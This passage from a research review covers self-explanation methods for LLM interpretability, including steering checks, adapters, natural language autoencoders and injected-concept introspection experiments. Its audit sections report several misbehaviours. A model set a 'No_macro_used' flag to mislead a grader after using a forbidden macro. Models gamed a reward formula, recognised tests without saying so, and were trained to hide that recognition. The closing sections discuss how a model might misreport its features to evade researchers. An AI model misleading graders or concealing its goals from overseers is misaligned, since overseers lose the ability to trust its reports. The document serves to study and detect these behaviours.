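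The highest activation a feature reaches on ordinary text is a useful guide to how strongly to steer it. An effect that appears only at ten times that level may be real, but it isn't good evidence of what the feature normally does. Clamping the feature to zero where it is naturally active avoids extreme values, and should weaken the effect if the explanation is right.

### A checking procedure

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an explanation of a feature should predict something that could turn out false, because many features affect several behaviours when researchers steer with them, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and share their effects with other features. Five checks together cover most of the failures above.

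| Check | Failure it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Content from the prompt or adapter, and effects that any large disturbance would cause | An explanation that is related to the feature but too broad |
| Several strengths | Definitions that change with strength, refusals that replace the definition, and effects that need unnatural activations | A mistake that stays the same at every strength |
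| Repeated samples | Guesses that vary from one attempt to the next | A default answer that the model gives every time |
| New texts that should activate the feature | A wrong meaning, or an effect that differs from the trigger | Other triggers that the explanation leaves out |
| Activating examples | A missing word, spelling or context, and features that detect one thing but produce another | Effects on the output that the examples don't reveal |

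Random vectors are most useful as controls when they go through the whole procedure, including the choice of steering strength. Suppose a researcher generates explanations for a feature and for 19 random vectors, then counts how many texts written from each explanation activate the feature. If the feature's direction contained no information about what activates it, its own explanation would score higher than all 19 others only about one time in twenty. Directions of other real features are a harder control because they are more likely to produce specific explanations.

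Steering with a random vector often has little effect on a model's behaviour. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding to them, rotation in a plane defined by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. Because the sixth was an exception, researchers have reason to run a random-direction control each time. When the prompt asks for a definition, the model will usually give one even when steered with a random vector, so the researcher has to compare what the definitions say.

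Repeated samples need some randomness in how the model chooses its words. Varying the wording of the question also helps, since the same prompt can cause the same mistake every time. The new texts should include near misses. For feature 41101, they could include ordinary functions that don't respond to events, along with event handlers in several programming languages.

These checks would have quickly shown that the "mound of earth" definition was misleading, because it changed at the next steering strength and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. The "hair" feature is harder because an explanation based on steering would stay consistent across samples and beat random vectors on the steered text, but new texts about hair might not activate the feature. The researcher should then keep "hair" as a description of what the feature promotes, test it on fresh steered text, and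 use activating examples to find out what triggers the feature.

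## Whether self-explanation scales to very capable models

Researchers have developed most self-explanation methods on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Whether these methods will work on much more capable models depends on whether explanations improve as models grow, the methods remain practical to run, and researchers can trust what such a model writes about itself. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. For example, a model that gets better at describing its features may also get better at describing them misleadingly.

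### Qwen models and the Taboo baseline

Pepper and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They had no good public SAEs for these models, so they used Wikipedia topic vectors from the middle half of each model's layers. They counted an explanation as successful if the correct topic was among its 100 closest matches, out of nearly 50,000.

Larger models have more knowledge of most subjects and write better descriptions, so a rising score might only reflect general ability. To control for this, the researchers had each model play a version of the game Taboo. For example, it had to describe bananas clearly enough for someone to guess the topic, but without using the word "banana" or an obvious synonym. The model received an ordinary written prompt with no inserted vector, and the researchers scored the descriptions the same way.

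The Taboo score levelled off at an intermediate model size. The adapters' score was lower than the Taboo score at every size but kept rising up to 72 billion parameters, so the gap narrowed. Without an adapter, the models succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time at every size, so increasing model size alone didn't make the untrained method work on these vectors.

Pepper and colleagues conclude that self-interpretation improves faster than general capability. But the gap would also narrow because a score that is already high has less room to rise. They treat the Taboo score as a ceiling, although self-explanations could exceed it because, unlike Taboo descriptions, they are allowed to name the topic.

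The trend is also less smooth at each model's best single layer. There, the correct topic was the top match for 39.9 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's explanations, but only 32.3 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's. These two models have residual streams of the same dimension, so their adapters are the same size, about 26 million numbers each. Elsewhere in the series, larger models have larger adapters, which may explain some of the improvement.

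For SAE features, the closest test of scaling compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, using Goodfire's SAEs. The hit rate was higher in the larger model, rising from 36.4 to 48.1 per cent for untrained self-explanation and from 59.2 to 69.7 per cent for the best adapter. The model under study also writes the test texts, so a larger model could raise every score by writing better ones. However, the existing labels scored about 50 per cent in both models, which suggests that the explanations themselves improved. With only two models and two different SAEs, this is weak evidence of a trend.

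### Larger explainers and different features

Meng and colleagues trained verbalizers for three sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how often the explanations agreed with existing labels when each verbalizer was trained on 12,000 examples.

| Model | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 24.5% |

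Agreement rises with size in both columns, but each cell comes from one training run on a different SAE. The larger models' features might be easier to explain or more accurately labeled. Depth matters about as much as size, since the largest model did worse at its latest layer than the mid-sized model did at its earliest.

Another of their experiments suggests that a more capable explainer accounts for only part of the increase. When they translated the smallest model's features for the 27-billion-parameter verbalizer, agreement was barely higher than with the small model's own verbalizer. If skill at explaining were the main cause, the large verbalizer should have done much better on the same features. The translation may have lost information, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the features.

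Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on images by keeping the image encoder and its features fixed and changing only the language model that described the steered image. Explanations improved on all four scores as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. This is the cleanest of the three trends, and it supports the modest prediction that a better language model will describe the same features better. It is weak evidence about the features of a larger model, because the features here belonged to an encoder with only 400 million parameters. The largest language model was also the one that described a bird when shown a blank image with no feature inserted.

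No controlled comparison exists for the largest models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An NLA turns a whole activation into text and back. The Opus NLA reconstructed activations least well but did best on four of five tests of what its explanations revealed. The training budgets differed, and the researchers warn against reading the results as a trend.

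None of these experiments shows what happens when a model has concepts that people lack words for. Wikipedia topics have names by definition, and Meng and colleagues tested only features that already had a clear label. Extrapolating to somewhat larger models and familiar concepts seems reasonable, but doing so for the unfamiliar concepts of a much more capable model is mostly guesswork.

### The cost of explaining a large dictionary

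Training an adapter takes little compute, even for a fairly large model. Pepper and colleagues report about 10 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model in their discussion, but their appendix lists 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs, or 27 to 45 GPU-hours. Either figure is small for an organisation that can train such a model. Labels shouldn't be a bottleneck either, since the gains diminished beyond 20,000 to 30,000 labelled features. Testing the explanations by generation scoring took 59 GPU-hours for the same model, more than training the adapter.

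Using the explainer on a whole dictionary is more expensive. A common estimate, which Ferrando and colleagues also use, is that passing T tokens through a model with P parameters takes about 2PT arithmetic operations. Suppose a self-explanation takes 100 tokens, including the prompt, and the dictionary has F features. Compare this with collecting activating examples from ten million tokens of text:

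self-explanation: 2P × 100 × F

corpus pass: 2P × 10,000,000

Self-explanation and the corpus pass take the same amount of computation at F = 100,000. For a dictionary of 34 million features, self-explanation would take 340 times as much as the corpus pass, or 2,040 times as much with six candidates per feature. P cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a model of any size.

External explanation also needs an explainer call of roughly 1,000 tokens for each feature, but the explainer can be a small model. If the model under study has ten times as many parameters as the explainer, a 100-token self-explanation takes as much compute as a 1,000-token explainer call. Above that ratio, self-explanation takes more compute per feature. It still makes sense for a few thousand features that matter to an audit, or for features too rare to appear in the corpus.

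NLAs take far more compute, since reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would generate about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rule out reading every token during a production model's reinforcement learning, where probes or SAEs might still be feasible. However, an NLA seems to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, so researchers may not have to train a new one for every version, although the team didn't study this carefully.

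### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. This tests whether text generated from a frontier model's activations can help people learn something they didn't already know. It doesn't show that a frontier model can label an SAE dictionary, because NLAs describe whole activations and not single features.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, NLA explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the explanations repeatedly named the language of the upcoming response and rarely named any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt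 had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. This is strong support for the explanations because they suggested a hypothesis that the researchers could check without the NLA.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each SAE feature contributes to an output. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem, and the early answer contributed more to the output than the tool's answer did.

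Anthropic also used NLAs on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In one training task, the model used a macro despite being instructed not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead the task's grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of behaviour further in Opus 4.6, using a toy problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The explanations mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference, as they had when they changed a planned rhyme. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. But the behaviour was fragile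 and didn't seem to occur on Anthropic's public service.

The researchers selected these cases, so the cases don't show how often an NLA explanation would have misled the auditors. Each check also took a lot of human work.

### Suspicions of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but when they don't, that is only weak evidence that they suspect nothing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. It raised the subject unprompted in 2.3 per cent of tests, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

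Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed signs that the model was aware of being tested on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the explanation of any token referred to a test. Of the 16 evaluations, 10 had a rate above 5 per cent, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

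Nobody can directly observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to look more realistic. These results support comparisons between tests but don't validate the percentages. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

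Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, which gave them a label for each prompt. They also trained it not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier activations, using probes, Activation Oracles and a method that converts activations into scores for words. None of these methods predicted it reliably, even though the model mostly used obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

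That result should lower confidence in reading unstated beliefs from activations, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's findings. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test an NLA, and they built every method on the original model before applying it to the retrained one. The sign might also appear for reasons other than the model recognizing a test.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Self-explanation prompts usually tell the model that there is something to describe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models could notice an inserted concept without being told that one was present. The prompt said that a researcher might inject a "thought" into the model's activations, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

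Lindsey represented a word such as "bread" with the same kind of vector that Pepper and colleagues used for topics. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Without the first condition, the model could write the word because steering made it likely, read its own output, and infer what had happened.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random vectors had to be injected at about four times the strength to produce any reports of an injection, and even then produced them in only 9 of 100 trials.

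Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable of the nine released models tested, but success was only weakly related to capability among the others. Post-training seems to matter at least as much. None of the models Lindsey tested with only pretraining succeeded at a higher rate than it gave false alarms.

Two teams replicated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in detail and reported similar results for Qwen3-235B, one of Lederman and Mahowald's models. The first two rows of the table give Lederman and Mahowald's highest rates for any layer, and the others give Macar and colleagues' results.

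| Model | Reported an injection | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

(Qwen's two rates come from different layers. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.)

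The last row shows that a model may be able to notice much more than it usually reports. Refusal training seems to teach models to deny having internal states, and removing the direction associated with refusal made reports of an injection six times as common. Macar and colleagues also trained a single added vector that raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms. The ability does not require a large model. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the task and raised its accuracy from 0.4 per cent to 85 per cent.

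### Noticing a concept without knowing what it is

The models Lederman and Mahowald tested often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, but they should have been related to the injected concept if the models had partly identified it.

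They argue that a model first detects that something is unusual, and names the concept only because steering makes the word more likely. When they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it named the concept much less often. Macar and colleagues also found that detecting and naming use largely separate mechanisms, and that naming happens in later layers.

Some reports of an injection are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it rarely said this of another model, it claimed 29 per cent of the time under a strong injection that it felt as though it had hands. At the better layers, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made these false claims, so the effect seems real but smaller than the raw rates suggest.

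The 20 per cent figure doesn't measure how often self-explanations are right, because a model can define a placeholder without noticing an injection. The researcher may only need steering to make the right word more likely. But detecting an injection wouldn't make the model's description of it more accurate. A random-vector control would also show that "apple" is another default answer.

### Labels from weaker models

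A very capable model may have features for things that the labelling model can't interpret, such as a step in an unfamiliar proof. The labels for such features would probably be vague, and a model trained on those labels would learn to explain those features vaguely. Training on more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

Testing explanations against the feature's activations is a partial answer, because the result doesn't depend on the label. Among 4,541 test features in Llama-3.1-8B, Pepper and colleagues found 30 for which neither the existing label nor any paraphrase led to any text that activated the feature, while an adapter's explanation did so in ten out of ten attempts. In another SAE they found 87 such features out of 3,243. These are small fractions, and the researchers were looking for extreme cases, but the results show that a model can improve on a useless label and that a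 test can detect the improvement.

The test would work even if the researchers didn't understand the explanation, since they only need to measure the activation, but they would need to understand it to decide whether the feature was dangerous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some information into words. For example, a model might be unable to describe the input that triggers its backdoor, even if other methods could find the trigger in the model's activations.

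### Explanations that please the reader

Training on labels rewards explanations that resemble an earlier explainer's, and training on human preferences rewards answers that people like. Neither directly rewards a true description of a vector. When an NLA explanation sounds like a thought, that may also be partly because the NLA's starting text did. Claude wrote that text in response to a prompt that asked what a language model must be "thinking about", and the researchers say this prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

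Questions can also encourage a model to say what the questioner wants to hear. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their NLA into an oracle that answers questions, simple changes of wording raised or lowered its scores by up to 10 per cent. They give more weight to a theme that an NLA mentions without being asked, because no question has suggested it.

A reward based on the feature's activations removes much of the incentive to please, because an attractive explanation earns no reward if the texts written from it don't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* already trains with such a reward, but found that it can favour narrow explanations. Pepper and colleagues propose going further by rewarding models for accurate reports about their own computations.

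### Reasons to misreport

A model that recognises an intervention may also recognise that someone is studying it. If it had a goal that it expected the researchers to remove, it would have a reason to describe the related features as something harmless. None of the injection experiments found a model doing this, and models rarely noticed the injection without a hint. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. But the Gemma result shows that a model's usual denials don't reliably indicate what it could detect, and later training may change how often it notices.

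Keeping the model frozen doesn't solve this, because the model keeps any deceptive habits it already has, although a simple adapter has little room to learn new ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA's verbalizer may be honest even if the original model wouldn't be, because training rewards it for including whatever helps to reconstruct the activation. They haven't tested this on a model that tries to deceive them.

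Researchers could also use a different, more trusted model as the explainer, since related models can often explain each other's SAE features. But the most trusted model may well be smaller than the one under study, and Meng and colleagues only translated features from smaller models to a larger one.

The best check is again generation scoring, with another model writing the texts so that the model being explained isn't asked about itself. A false explanation should then fail, whether or not it was deliberate. Clamping the feature to zero provides a second check.

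These tests are harder for a model to manipulate than a written answer, but it may still be able to. Lindsey found that Claude models could strengthen their internal representation of a word when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. The test texts should therefore look like ordinary input and not mention the feature or the test.

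An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose 95 per cent of a feature's activating texts are code reviews, and the rest suggest that nobody is monitoring the model. The explanation "code reviews" could score 100 per cent on generation and 0.97 on detection (F1), yet omit what an auditor most needs to know. Pepper and colleagues warn that accurate labels don't guarantee coverage of every safety-relevant feature, and an accurate label for one feature may likewise miss some of its triggers. To find these, someone has to read the activating texts that the explanation doesn't fit.

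External explanation has a similar weakness, because capable models usually read the texts that activate a feature and score the labels. A model with a reason to hide something could write misleading labels for another model's features, or score labels carelessly.
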